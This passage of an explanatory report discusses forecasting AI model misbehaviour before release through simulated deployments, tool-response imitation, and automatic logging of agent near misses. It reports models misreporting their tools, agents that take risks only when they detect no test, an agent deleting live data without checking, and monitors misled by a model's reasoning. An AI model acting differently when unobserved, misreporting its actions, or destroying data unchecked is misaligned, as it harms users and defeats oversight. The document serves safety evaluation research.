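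The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools about three times as often as its predecessor. Across three releases, there were 13 cases where the rate of a kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted the direction correctly in 7 of them.

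Forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The forecast for the browser trick was 21 times too low, mostly because the simulated setting differed from the real one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than assuming no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. The simulation is most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one.

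Using real conversations in tests also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. A detector classified at least 98.9% of runs from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. An agent that takes risks only when it sees no sign of a test is therefore more likely to take them in such tests.

### Too rare or too costly to simulate

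Williams and colleagues assume that their search will detect a new kind of misbehaviour if the sample contains at least ten examples. With about 700,000 conversations, they could expect to catch behaviours that occur at least once in 35,000 responses. They acknowledge that the method would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. A sample of 700,000 has about a 7% chance of containing one, but a service that handles 100 million conversations would have ten on average.

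Importance sampling is one suggested remedy, and extrapolating from risk scores is another possibility. Neither would reveal a danger that comes from a new ability, such as access to a company's storage, if no old conversation involves that ability.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions change things outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased agent work on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had a language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 coding runs by its employees. The imitator could consult the original run, a copy of the code and past tool responses, and had read-only access to network services. Another model was shown a real run and a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, almost the same as guessing.

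A convincing simulated response can still be wrong about the consequences of an action. In a simulation of the PocketOS task, the imitator might have reported that the staging volume was gone but not mentioned that live data was lost with it. The record would still show that the agent ran the command without checking first, so an evaluator who counted unchecked deletions would find the risk even though the simulation showed no loss of live data. None of the study's 20 categories covers this.

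### Counting near misses

An unchecked deletion that happens to do no harm is a near miss. People seldom report near misses, because nothing went wrong and often nobody noticed. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues, but a process that relies on reports will not capture most near misses. Software can log them automatically. For each action that could destroy data, the log would show whether the agent checked first, what its permissions allowed, and whether a working backup existed. It would also count the runs without such an action.

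Reconstructing an accident shows which steps led to the loss, and the log shows how common each step is. The table uses invented figures for an agent that completes a million tasks.

| Step | Share of the previous row | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes data | 2% of tasks | 20,000 |
| It doesn't check for a backup first | 95% | 19,000 |
| It has chosen the wrong data | 1 in 200 | 95 |
| No working backup exists | 1 in 1,000 | 0.095 |

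The estimate is about one permanent loss per 10 million tasks, which is as rare as the catastrophe that deployment simulation would miss. The first three rows come from the log. The last row needs a separate audit, because 95 cases are too few to measure a chance of one in 1,000. If an audit of 5,000 databases found five without a working backup, the standard error of that estimated chance would be about 45% of its value.

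The calculation assumes that backups are no more likely to be missing when the agent picks the wrong data. But at PocketOS, deleting the wrong volume also deleted the backups inside it. If that always happened and no other copy existed, the agent would cause 95 permanent losses per million tasks, 1,000 times the estimate. The separate rates don't reveal links like this, so investigators need to examine individual accidents closely to find them.

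The log should be based on what the agent did, not on its reasons. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat its targets as simulated.

Logged near misses would also give deployment simulation better starting points. A developer could take 200 moments when the current agent was about to delete something, rerun each with the new model in a disposable copy of the environment, and count how often it skips checking first. A model that skips the check 95% of the time would do so in about 190 runs, compared with about 10 for one that skips it 5% of the time. The developer could therefore tell them apart before either had lost any real data.
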